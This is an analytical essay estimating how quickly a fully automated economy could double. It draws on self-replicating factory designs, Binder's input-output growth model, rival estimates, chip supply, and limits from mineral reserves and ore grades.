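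A rough calculation shows how quickly solar collectors built from Mercury's rock could multiply. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9 kilowatts per square metre. Suppose that collectors turn a third of it into useful power and that a tenth of this power is used to launch rock off the planet, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Each square metre of collector then launches about a tonne of rock a year. If half of that rock becomes new collectors at 4 kilograms per square metre, it makes about 130 square metres of them. If new collectors start work in batches every five years, each batch enlarges the swarm about 660-fold, and a swarm that starts with one square kilometre of collectors could dismantle the planet in a little under thirty years.

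Nearly all of the planet is removed in the last few years, so the size of the seed hardly matters. The other assumptions do matter. If the collectors weigh ten times as much, the job takes about forty years. If each batch takes ten years instead of five, it takes about fifty.

The calculation's most important assumption is that mines, refineries and launchers weigh nothing, although the swarm can't grow unless they multiply along with the collectors. If each square metre of collector needed another 400 kilograms of such equipment, dismantling Mercury would take about eighty years. The loop also has to run without human labour from the first batch, at temperatures that can pass 400°C on the planet's day side. Energy and raw material would allow Mercury to be dismantled within decades, but the calculation assumes a working version of the self-copying industry that the NASA team was trying to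 design.

### What people have built

A self-copying machine is less impressive the more its surroundings provide. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Real machines have been closer to this case than to the lunar factory. In the 1950s Lionel Penrose made wooden blocks that hooked together into copies of a starting pair, but people had to cut the blocks and shake the tray that held them.

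RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, designs 3D printers that make many of their own plastic parts. By 2008, one had printed a set of these parts for a second machine. People supplied the motors, circuit boards, metal rods, fasteners and plastic, and assembled the printer.

Laboratory robots have copied or enlarged themselves using modules that people made. At Cornell University in 2005, Hod Lipson's group built a small tower of four cubes that could bend over, pick up more cubes and stack them into a second tower within minutes. The researchers had made every cube, including its motor, magnets and processor, and they placed new cubes where the tower could reach them. In 2025 Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, demonstrated robots made of magnetic bars that attach more bars to themselves to form more capable shapes. People had made these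 bars too, including the motors and batteries inside. A machine can therefore assemble a copy of itself from a few finished modules, but joining modules is a small part of the work in a real factory.

Industry came closer to robots making robots. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese firm Fanuc announced a plant where robots, supervised by 100 staff, would make other robots and electronic equipment. Fanuc still depended on outside suppliers for its metal and chips. Nobody has yet built a system, even a small one, that prints and assembles its parts and makes its motors and chips from raw material.

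### What a design on paper can settle

The designs are good evidence that no law of physics forbids a self-copying factory. The elements are available, sunlight supplies enough energy, and each main process either exists or resembles one that does. Von Neumann had already dealt with the logical paradox of self-copying in the 1940s. The NASA team also argued from the existing economy. The world's machines are made from a finite number of kinds of part, and existing machines make all of them, so some set of machines can make every machine in the set. The argument is sound, but it allows the set to be as large as the whole economy. The team said that the smallest workable set was unknown, and nobody has determined it since.

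Reliability is much harder to judge from a drawing. The lunar factory's acid plant, which handles hydrofluoric acid, has 34 subsystems and 111 pipe junctions, each with at least one valve. If a valve lasts ten years on average, one fails about every five weeks. Repair robots would have to replace each failed valve without losing much hydrogen, and another part of the factory would have to make the new one. The designs allow for repairs, but without failure rates from real equipment, nobody can say how much of the factory's output those repairs would use up.

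Cost is just as uncertain. A factory might be able to make all of its own parts, but at a higher cost than ordinary factories. Nobody would then pay for a second copy except where shipping is very expensive, as it is to the Moon because of launch costs. On Earth, the savings would have to come from labour and speed.

*Advanced automation for space missions* describes the 1980 study's assessment of the technology NASA would need to make such missions feasible by the end of the century. More than 25 years after that date, there is still no factory on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues argue that much of the recommended technology has been developed anyway, mostly by commercial industry. No government has paid to combine these technologies, so the delay reflects a lack of funding as much as engineering difficulty.

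AGI would shorten the design work far more than the testing. The NASA team never made a complete parts list, which might take 50,000 hours of work. A thousand AI workers at human speed could finish it in about two days. They could also redesign each part to suit the factory's own materials and simulate the result. But confirming that a furnace lining lasts five years takes five years, unless engineers find a faster test they can trust.

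## What production statistics imply about an economy without human labour

Existing economies already make their own machines, and statisticians record what each industry uses. These economies therefore offer better evidence than paper designs of how much machinery a self-copying industrial base needs and how quickly that machinery wears out. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses American records of this kind to estimate that a fully automated economy would double about once a year.

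His main source is an input-output table, which lists what every industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. An entry might show how many dollars of electricity a smelter uses to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. As Binder explains, the Census Bureau surveys firms every five years, and the tables take so long to compile that the latest detailed set covers 2017. Other tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

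### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy consists of smelters and machine shops, with free ore and no workers. Making a tonne of metal a year takes one tonne of machines. Making a tonne of machines a year also takes one tonne of machines, plus a tonne of metal. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If the economy has 100 tonnes of machines and puts half in each industry, the smelters make 50 tonnes of metal a year and the shops turn it into 50 tonnes of machines. Ten tonnes replace worn-out machines, and the other 40 add to the stock. As long as the owners keep dividing new machines equally between the two industries, the economy grows at 40 per cent a year. With continuous reinvestment, it doubles every 1.7 years.

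With 80 tonnes of machines in smelters and 20 in shops, the shops can make only 20 tonnes of machines a year. Half of those replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 10 per cent while most of the smelters stand idle. Putting 80 tonnes in the shops is no better, because they run out of metal.

No other split can keep growing faster than 40 per cent a year. Suppose a tonne of metal sells for half the price of a tonne of machines. A smelter then earns 40 per cent a year on its machines after paying for wear, and a shop earns the same after paying for wear and metal. Since neither industry earns more than that, no combination of them can grow steadily at a higher rate, even if they reinvest everything they earn.

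### The growth rate as an eigenvalue

Binder's calculation does the same for 398 industries. It starts from a material balance, which states that everything an economy produces must go somewhere:

x = Ax + B(dx/dt) + Dx + c

Here x lists each industry's yearly output in dollars. The matrix A gives the goods that each industry uses up for every dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. The capital matrix B gives the value of the machines and buildings that an industry must have in place for each dollar of yearly output. An industry needs more of them to expand, so B multiplies dx/dt, the rate at which output rises. D covers replacing worn-out capital, and c is household consumption. The equation has no exports because Binder treats the economy as closed.

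To find the fastest steady growth, he sets consumption to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate g. Then dx/dt equals gx, and the equation becomes

(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix. The left side is what remains of each good after current production and repairs. The right side is the new capital that growth at rate g requires. The two sides match only for particular values of g, called eigenvalues, and each comes with its own mix of industries, called an eigenvector. In the two-industry case, the equation reduces to 1 = 2(g + 0.1), so g is 0.4.

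With 398 industries there are many eigenvalues, but most would require some industry to have negative output. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees one solution in which no industry does. Its g is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which the economy can grow if it reinvests everything. The argument from prices also carries over, because at one set of prices every industry earns exactly g on its capital.

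### Robots, computing and labour costs

Binder first supposes that labour is free. If plants produce as much from their equipment as American plants actually do, the growth rate is 0.61 a year and the economy doubles in 1.1 years. But many factories are idle at night and at weekends. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could make in an emergency, with staff around the clock and normal stops for maintenance. At this level, which Binder calls emergency utilization, the growth rate rises to 0.85. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, the rate would be 1.38 and the economy would double in six months. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between these last two cases.

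Machines that run longer may wear out sooner, but the official depreciation rates depend only on age. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be 0.025 lower at emergency utilization and about 0.09 lower at 168 hours a week.

Robots and computers are capital too, so the economy has to make them. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour. If it works almost all the time, it earns back its cost in about six weeks. The AI that controls the robot runs in a data centre, where a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs) costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, and because people work only about 2,000 hours a year, one server replaces about 130 workers.

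These costs lower growth at emergency utilization only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.79. Robot factories make up 1.4 per cent of the fastest-growing economy's output, and data centres 0.5 per cent. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times the computing, growth would fall to 0.46 and the economy would take 1.5 years to double instead of 0.88. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than 40 per cent.

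The estimate of computing needs therefore matters more than those small shares suggest. Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. In Binder's results, the time the economy needs to reproduce its capital, 1/g, rises roughly in proportion to the cost of robots and computing. If that pattern held up to a hundredfold increase in both costs, growth would fall to about 0.1 a year and the economy would double in around seven years. Binder expects high computing costs to be temporary, because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability keeps falling.

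### Construction delays and consumption

A half-built factory uses up steel and concrete but produces nothing. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the economy more than doubles during a year of construction. Binder accounts for this by multiplying the capital requirement for each good by e^(gτ), where g is the growth rate and τ is the delay before the good starts work. The growth rate now appears on both sides of the equation, so he guesses a value, solves for a new one and repeats until the two agree.

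A one-year delay for structures lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.60, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.49. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install some of the material near the end. Binder's combined estimate uses a six-month delay for structures, which corresponds to about a year of construction, and a one-month delay for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years.

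Each row of the table adds one more complication to the ones above it. The figures are growth rates per year.

| Complication added | Emergency utilization | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Household consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before accounting for consumption, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilization and in about nine months at 168 hours a week. Consumption lengthens these doubling times to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

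The last row comes from a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The planner's best growth rate is (g − ρ)/η, where ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder's figures fit a ρ of 0.1 a year and an η of 1.5, which imply that people reinvest 54 to 60 per cent of net output, far more than they do today. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out capital. If an automated economy also reinvested only a fifth of its net output, growth of 0.59 a year would drop to about 0.12, and the economy would take around six years to double.

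Binder thinks competition would push investment up. If two equal countries can each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one does so while the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. But the production tables don't show how much people will choose to save. A wealthy country without rivals might prefer to consume more.

American industry is about as well suited to copying itself as industry in other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for those countries at their current utilization, using data for only 45 industries. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable, the growth rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The rate for the United States is also 0.54 with these coarser data. Binder found no reliable figures for China, which he expects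 to grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

The von Neumann rate applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Suppose the two-industry economy starts with 80 tonnes of machines in smelters and 20 in shops. The quickest way to correct the imbalance is to put every new machine in the shops and let the smelters wear down. The two industries are equal after about 1.4 years, and the economy then grows at its full 40 per cent. It stays about seven months behind an economy that was balanced from the start.

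The United States has a similar imbalance. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of its output but 17.1 per cent of the fastest-growing mix. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5. These shares are measured at today's prices, which would change as the economy shifted. Ordering more machinery would not be enough, because the factories that make machine tools also need machine tools.

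Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a rough estimate of the delay. Investors put a fraction s of today's output into a separate robot economy every year, and that economy reinvests everything it makes. If k is the value of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, the robot economy matches the existing one after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s) years.

Because s is inside the logarithm, even a small investment is enough to start the process. Binder finds that total output doubles in about five years if investors divert 13 per cent of GDP, roughly what America now spends on physical capital. If they divert only 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve years.

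In Binder's fuller model, a planner decides how much each of 71 industries produces and where new capital goes, while households continue to consume what they do now. Binder tracks the output of utilities, mostly electricity, because everything else needs energy and power plants are slow to multiply. The table shows how many years utilities take to grow, including the cost of robots and computing but assuming no construction delays.

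| Growth in utility output | Current utilization | Emergency utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Fourfold | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eightfold | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Machinery and metal output double within months because they start so small. Over a long enough period, the best plan for producing almost any good is to build up the fastest-growing mix of goods first and switch to the desired good near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, by analogy with a driver who goes out of their way to use a fast road.

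The 2.4-year figure depends on very high investment, which passes 60 per cent of output by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth. With investment capped at 50 per cent and an average construction delay of half a year, utilities take 4.3 years to double, then 2.3 years to double again. With investment capped at 30 per cent and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70 per cent doesn't help, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster.

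Tearing down shops and offices for parts would save a few months at most. People still use most existing buildings, and houses contain little that a factory needs. Consumers could also put off buying cars and refrigerators, but durable goods account for less than 2 per cent of consumption.

Investors may need time to respond, and the first robot-built factories could take longer than later ones. But the economy may already have shifted towards robots and chips by the time full automation arrives. Binder includes none of these effects. All these years come after the wait for capable robots, but even the slow case takes less than a seventh of the fifty years.

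### Factories without people

Today's factories have parking, offices and payroll departments for their workers. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes such things from the calculation. Binder cuts office buildings entirely but keeps warehouses, and he takes 10 per cent off the cost of vehicles that would no longer need driver's cabs and factory buildings that would no longer need bathrooms. He also removes many of the services that firms buy to manage their staff. With delays estimated separately for each industry, these cuts raise growth at emergency utilization from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, which shortens the doubling time to about nine and a half months.

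Binder trusts this change most, and it seems the safest, though a robot economy would need some new support services. His estimates of the delays are more debatable. He assumes that AGI eliminates all regulatory delays and that builders match the fastest projects on record. Some steps still take time, such as letting concrete set and slowly heating furnace linings.

He then considers three ways to produce more with less capital:

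- Average plants could catch up with the best ones. In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50 per cent more than the average from the same inputs, and Binder assumes that AGI can close a third of this gap.
- Manufacturers could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a thirty-year machine, so the machine's later decades are worth almost nothing.
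- Firms could use more robot labour and less specialised machinery, since in Binder's model robots and computing cost only about 8 per cent of a human wage.

These changes, together with removing human facilities, bring growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year. The range comes from the assumptions about short-lived equipment, and its upper end relies on limits that the AI model Claude estimated for each component without test data. The shift to robot labour is also uncertain, because economists have measured how firms respond to small wage changes but never to a fall of 92 per cent.

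Old production methods provide more direct evidence on labour and capital. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people per tonne than a modern one but needed less machinery. Such a mill would be attractive again if robots were cheap. Binder calculates that the free-labour growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced workers with machines. For each of 97 goods that he could compare across the decades, he used his model to select the best method from five tables dated between 1947 and 2017.

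For goods that Binder could compare in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, the older methods raise growth to 1.12 a year once the human facilities are gone. Including less comparable goods, better management and short-lived equipment raises it to between 1.69 and 1.84. His overall range for existing and past methods is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He has not recalculated the effects of depletion for this mix of methods.

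Construction delays reduce the extra growth that faster reproduction brings. Suppose machines could reproduce at a rate κ a year if new machines started work at once, but each one has to wait τ years. The growth rate g then satisfies g = κe^(−gτ). With κ at 0.8 and a half-year delay, g is 0.59. Doubling κ raises it to 0.98, or by 65 per cent. With a two-year delay, doubling κ raises g only from 0.38 to 0.54, or by 44 per cent.

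### Earlier estimates of the same growth

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar doubling time in 2025 with much simpler arithmetic. Their note for Forethought compares the value of American factories' equipment and buildings with the value those factories add to their materials each year. In 2022 manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) If all the added value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could shorten this two- to fourfold, so they estimate about a year or less. They ignore the cost of human labour because they think running factories day and night would more than make up for it.

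Davidson and Hadshar's second method, to which they give less weight, starts with a robot that costs $100,000. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and they assume a robot does six times as much by working around the clock and more productively than average. The robot then pays for itself in five months. But its price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the robots would have to pay for new factories ten times as quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would also replace the engineers and managers.

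Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the first doubling time is less precise than a figure of one year suggests. Their main text gives "on the order of a year", but their appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". Their agreement with Binder is not independent confirmation, because they credit him and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting their first method, and both calculations use American government data on capital. Binder's calculation is more complete because it includes the mines, power plants and roads that factories depend on.

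Robin Hanson's earlier estimate, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), came from a conventional growth model in which computers first help human workers and later replace them. In such models, adding machines to a fixed workforce brings smaller and smaller gains. If capital accounts for a third of production, doubling it raises output by only 26 per cent. But if machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, so output doubles. Hanson found that growth could become at least ten times faster.

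His model treats all capital as one substance, so it cannot show whether steel or electricity would run short first. Binder's tables can show this, but not growth speeding up, because each calculation holds technology fixed. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* surveys models with a much wider range of outcomes, from slower growth to output that becomes infinite in a finite time.

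### Does a table from 2017 still apply?

In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel America would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he was right to within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence that the mix of inputs industries use changes slowly, but weaker evidence about an economy in which machinery's share of output rises sixteenfold. Binder counters that firms can always build another plant like the last one, and will change their methods only if the new ones are better. This argument works for anything the economy can reproduce.

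Binder's growth rates are probably too high because he uses net capital values, which fall as machines age. A press that has lost half its value may still stamp nearly as many panels as a new one, so old factories appear to need little capital for their output. In an economy that doubles every year, half the machines are less than a year old, and the economy has to pay full price for nearly all of them. As an extreme case, suppose today's machines are worth half what they cost new but work just as well. A fast-growing economy would then need twice the capital Binder assumes, and his growth rate of 0.79 a year would fall to a little over 0.4, with a doubling time of about 1.6 years. The real effect is smaller, because old machines break down more often and produce less.

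Even a table of 398 industries can't show every shortage, because one entry can combine a common machine with another that only a single firm knows how to make. Coarser data don't always exaggerate growth, though. The growth rate Binder calculates for the United States at current utilization is about 11 per cent lower with 45 industries than with 398, because the coarser table mixes industries that need little capital with ones that need a lot.

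The delays he uses in Part 3 leave out time spent on waiting lists for goods such as turbines and transformers. A transformer may take three months to build but years to arrive, because the factory is working through earlier orders. Once the economy has enough transformer factories, the waiting list disappears. But during the first few years, long waits for such parts could delay everything that needs them.

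### Can chip production keep pace?

Advanced chips are the most likely example of a shortage that the tables don't show. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that factories for the most advanced chips might be the hardest part of the economy to double every year. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even if they cost much more than he assumes. If chip plants take longer to build, the economy can start more of them at once.

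The reader was not convinced, because money may not be enough to expand such a complex industry so quickly. The shortage might also appear after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another commenter pointed out that extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits, may be hard to expand, while production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to expand.

Under Binder's assumptions, each robot needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a server can control about 30 robots around the clock. The number of robots in his model passes 20 million in about the fourth year, which would take roughly 670,000 servers with 5.3 million GPUs. By the eighth year there are hundreds of millions of robots, and 300 million of them would need 80 million GPUs. AI that does office and research work would need additional GPUs.

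If AI needed a thousand times as much computing as Binder assumes, the first 20 million robots would require more than five billion GPUs. Binder accepts that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth sharply, though he expects the slowdown to be brief. How much chips would slow growth therefore depends more on how efficiently AI can control a robot than on the average cost of a chip plant. His reply is convincing for an economy that has already built up its chip industry, but he hadn't examined chips separately in his model of the transition and said he would look into it.

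### Would land and capital become the next scarce factors?

Cheap labour makes whatever is used with it more valuable. One critic of the Davidson and Hadshar estimate argued that robots would therefore drive up the price of land, capital, energy and raw materials, which would then hold back growth. Davidson answered that the estimate already accounts for obtaining materials, since it is an estimate of how long the world's capital would take to duplicate itself if people used it only to mine materials and build factories.

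Capital would become expensive. In the two-industry economy, both industries earn 40 per cent a year, so nobody would lend at 5 per cent. But high returns draw investment into new machines, which relieve the shortage. Forethought notes that capital grows slowly today partly because little of it is used to make more capital, and partly because factories need people to run them.

High interest rates do make slow projects more expensive, and the same critic asked how anyone would pay for mines that take years to open. Davidson replied that a three-year construction time doesn't force the whole economy to double every three years. Builders could start enough mines to multiply the number of mines eightfold in three years, while other machines doubled annually. If spending on each mine is spread evenly over the three years, the average dollar is spent a year and a half before the mine opens, and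 the economy grows 2.8-fold in that time. A mine would tie up almost three times as much capital as its ordinary cost. According to Binder, that is affordable when mining is only about 1 per cent of output.

Finding the ore may be harder to speed up than building the mine. The critic cited an average of more than ten years from discovery to a completed feasibility study. If that delay stayed the same while the economy doubled every year, prospectors would have to look for deposits for an economy a thousand times larger than the one funding the search. Robots could drill test holes day and night, and Davidson questioned how much of the present delay is paperwork. Neither he nor the critic estimated how short the search could become.

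Land is a different kind of problem because factories can't make more of it. Binder's capital matrix leaves land out, so his calculation in effect assumes that suitable sites stay cheap. That is reasonable for the first few doublings, when factories can spread across little-used land, but becomes less so each time the economy doubles. A person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The analyses also don't yet show how many doublings the available land would allow.

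## How much growth the Earth's minerals allow

Binder's production tables assume that an economy can always get more ore by building more mines. That assumption is safe for a doubling or two. After that, whether it holds depends on how much metal is in the ground and how much machinery is needed to extract it.

### Reserves, resources and ordinary rock

The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes the standard figures for mineral reserves and resources every year. USGS (2026) defines reserves as the part of known deposits that miners could extract at a profit at the time of the estimate. Resources also include known deposits that are too poor to mine at a profit, and undiscovered deposits that geologists expect to find.

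The rest of the Earth's crust, outside these categories, contains on average about 63 parts per million of copper and 2 of tin, according to USGS's *Tin Statistics and Information*. At that concentration, the top kilometre of rock under the world's land holds around 25 trillion tonnes of copper, about 26,000 times the reserves, though almost none of it is in a form that anyone would mine today.

Reserves are more like a company's inventory than a measurement of what is left. Drilling is expensive, so mining companies look for only as much ore as their business needs. Reserves also change with prices. Copper sold for about $10,600 a tonne in America in 2025 (converted from the price per pound in Flanagan 2026, *Copper*). At that price, a known deposit where copper would cost $12,000 a tonne to mine is only a resource. It becomes a reserve if the price rises to $13,000, or if robots cut the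 cost of mining to $10,000.

World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since dug up 712 million tonnes, yet reserves had grown to 980 million by 2024. Estimates of total resources, which include undiscovered deposits, have grown too. In 1970 geologists estimated 1.6 billion tonnes. Flanagan now estimates 1.5 billion tonnes in known deposits and another 3.5 billion undiscovered.

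These numbers are rough. The USGS does not measure deposits itself, and some national figures have gone unrevised for years for lack of new information. Definitions of reserves also differ. Australia has 100 million tonnes of copper reserves under its national definition but 27 million under the stricter code for companies listed on its stock exchange. Still, even a fourfold error in the world total would change the answer by only two doublings.

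### A solar power system as a test case

Binder has estimated the materials needed for a minimal solar power system with thin panels, power lines and storage. The table starts from a system of 18 terawatts (TW), roughly the rate at which the world uses energy today. It shows how many times that system could double before it used up the reserves, or a larger stock that includes poorer and less certain sources. Masses are in millions of tonnes.

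| Element | Needed for 18 TW | Reserves | Doublings from reserves | Doublings from larger stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 495 | 87,000 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 980 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 140 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 6.0 | 4.8 | – |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.19 at most | 1.7 | – |

The larger stock of iron is the world's resources, which *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026) puts at 260 billion tonnes or more. For copper, it is Flanagan's 5 billion tonnes, which includes undiscovered deposits. *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026) puts nickel resources at more than 350 million tonnes. The larger stock of iodine is in the sea, which holds about 90 billion tonnes according to *Iodine* (Schnebele, 2026).

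Iodine and caesium run short first, and caesium mines have already run out in practice. USGS's *Rubidium* (2026) records that the Bikita mine in Zimbabwe exhausted its pollucite, the main caesium ore, in 2018, and that the Sinclair mine in Australia shipped the last of its profitable pollucite in 2019. But both elements are in the table because Binder chose perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, for the panels. Ordinary silicon panels need neither, so a shortage would lead builders to change panels long before it stopped them making electricity.

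The table doesn't account for wear. Binder designed the system to last only one year, since longer-lasting parts take more material and energy to make. If the system doubles every year and nobody recycles the old parts, it will have used twice as much metal as its working parts contain, so copper reserves allow about five doublings instead of six. If the system takes five years to double, it will have used almost eight times as much metal as it contains, and copper reserves allow only three doublings. Iodine reserves would run out before the system reached 18 TW.

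Short-lived parts are therefore reasonable only while growth is very fast. Once growth stops, a system that has used up the copper reserves and can't recycle will have no working parts a year later. Even if it recovered 95 per cent of the copper each year, half would be gone after fourteen years.

The solar power system is also only a small part of an economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of it still in use. If the whole economy kept using copper as it does now, reserves would let it double just over once. Even Flanagan's 5 billion tonnes would allow slightly less than three doublings.

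A self-copying industrial base could use copper more sparingly than today's economy does, because robots don't need houses. According to Flanagan, buildings take 42 per cent of the copper used in the United States, and industrial machinery takes 7 per cent. Robots would still need motors and power lines, so the saving is hard to estimate.

Iron looks less scarce, but growth would also depend on turning resources into reserves. Roughly 30 billion tonnes of iron and steel are in use. An economy ten times the size would need another 270 billion tonnes, three times the reserves and about equal to Tuck's minimum estimate of resources. Aluminium is less of a constraint. Merrill (2026), in *Bauxite and Alumina*, puts reserves of bauxite, the main ore, at 29 billion tonnes, enough for about 7 billion tonnes of metal. He describes the aluminium in clays and other materials as "essentially inexhaustible",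 although it costs more to extract.

### What poorer ore costs

Miners usually start with the best ore they can reach. As the ore gets poorer, they dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Copper ore averaged about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5 per cent now, so a tonne of copper now takes about 200 tonnes of ore, up from about 50. These tonnages assume no metal is lost in processing and exclude any barren rock on top of the ore.

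Binder assumes that the machinery a mine needs per tonne of metal rises in proportion to the amount of this rock. Smelting doesn't get harder, because the mine first concentrates poor ore to the same standard as rich ore. He estimates that doubling the copper stock would bring the worst ore in use down to about 0.37 per cent copper, and that a fivefold economy would bring it down to 0.25 per cent. The table gives his estimates of how much more mining capital each tonne of metal would require.

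| Metal | Economy 2× today | 5× today | 10× today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The figure for copper in a tenfold economy is probably too low. That economy would need 7.2 billion tonnes more copper, which exceeds Flanagan's total estimate, including undiscovered deposits. Binder thinks his smooth curve breaks down around that point, because the ore would contain only about 0.15 per cent copper.

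In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner proposed a threshold just below that. In ore, copper forms mineral grains that a mill can separate from the rest of the rock. Below about 0.1 per cent, most copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common minerals, and extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically. Binder estimates that this takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Nickel, tin, zinc and lead have a similar threshold, but iron and aluminium do not.

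Poorer metal ores slow growth very little before the barrier. Most of the slowdown in Binder's depletion results comes from oil and gas, where a twentyfold increase in capital lowers growth from 0.79 a year to 0.23. The same increase lowers growth only to 0.64 for iron, gold, silver and similar ores, and the effect is even smaller for copper, nickel, lead and zinc. None of the common metals in the table comes near a twentyfold increase.

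### Getting metal out fast enough

Mining can be too slow even when deposits are large enough. The world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year. At that rate, it would take 35 years to mine another 800 million tonnes, enough to double the copper stock. To double the stock in one year, an economy like today's would first need to double its mining capacity about five times, which would take five years if capacity could double yearly.

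The gap can be larger for scarce elements. Building the 18 TW solar system in one year would take about 70 per cent of that year's copper output and slightly more than all of its nickel output. It would also take 47 years of iodine output, excluding American production, for which USGS withholds the figures. Annual iodine production would therefore be the limit well before reserves ran out.

Mining has sometimes expanded quickly. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* reports that lithium output rose from 6,100 tonnes in 1994, not counting the United States, to 290,000 in 2025, doubling about every five and a half years. Stewart estimates that Indonesia, already by far the largest nickel producer, mined 13 per cent more nickel in 2025 than the year before. Both rates are far below a yearly doubling, but miners were responding to human demand, and nickel has been in surplus since 2022.

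A new mine takes at least thirteen years to go from discovery to production, counting the ten or more years that Davidson and Hadshar's critic cited and about three more for construction. The early doublings can skip part of this wait, because known deposits hold almost twice as much copper as people now have in use.

Automation could shorten the technical work. A company that now drills a deposit with five rigs could use five hundred, and AI could plan the mine as the samples came in. Robots could also build the roads, power lines and mill at the same time. But testing how the ore behaves in a mill takes weeks or months, and a survey of water and wildlife may have to cover a full year of seasons. A society in a hurry could make the political choice to skip the survey.

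Governments can also keep deposits closed for much longer than any of these steps takes. The Philippine province of Palawan has announced a 50-year ban on new mining permits, according to Stewart. Merrill reports that Guinea revoked a company's bauxite licences in 2025 after a dispute over a refinery. AGI might make a mine cleaner or offer better compensation to people living nearby, but they could still refuse.

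The deep sea is a good example of a deposit that is unmined mainly for lack of permission. Potato-sized nodules rich in manganese, nickel and cobalt lie on the Pacific floor, 4 to 6 kilometres down. A vehicle can vacuum them up and pump them to a ship, without drilling or blasting. One region, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, contains an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel, nearly twice the reserves on land. Stewart cites an estimate of 4.5 billion tonnes for seabed deposits worldwide. Nobody had mined the nodules commercially by 2025, and Binder blames the lack of international rules more than the technology. He may be too confident, since no machine has yet worked at that depth for years.

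### Substitutes, scrap and seawater

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. It conducts less well, so an aluminium cable must be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much because aluminium is much lighter. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times larger and heavier than copper ones.

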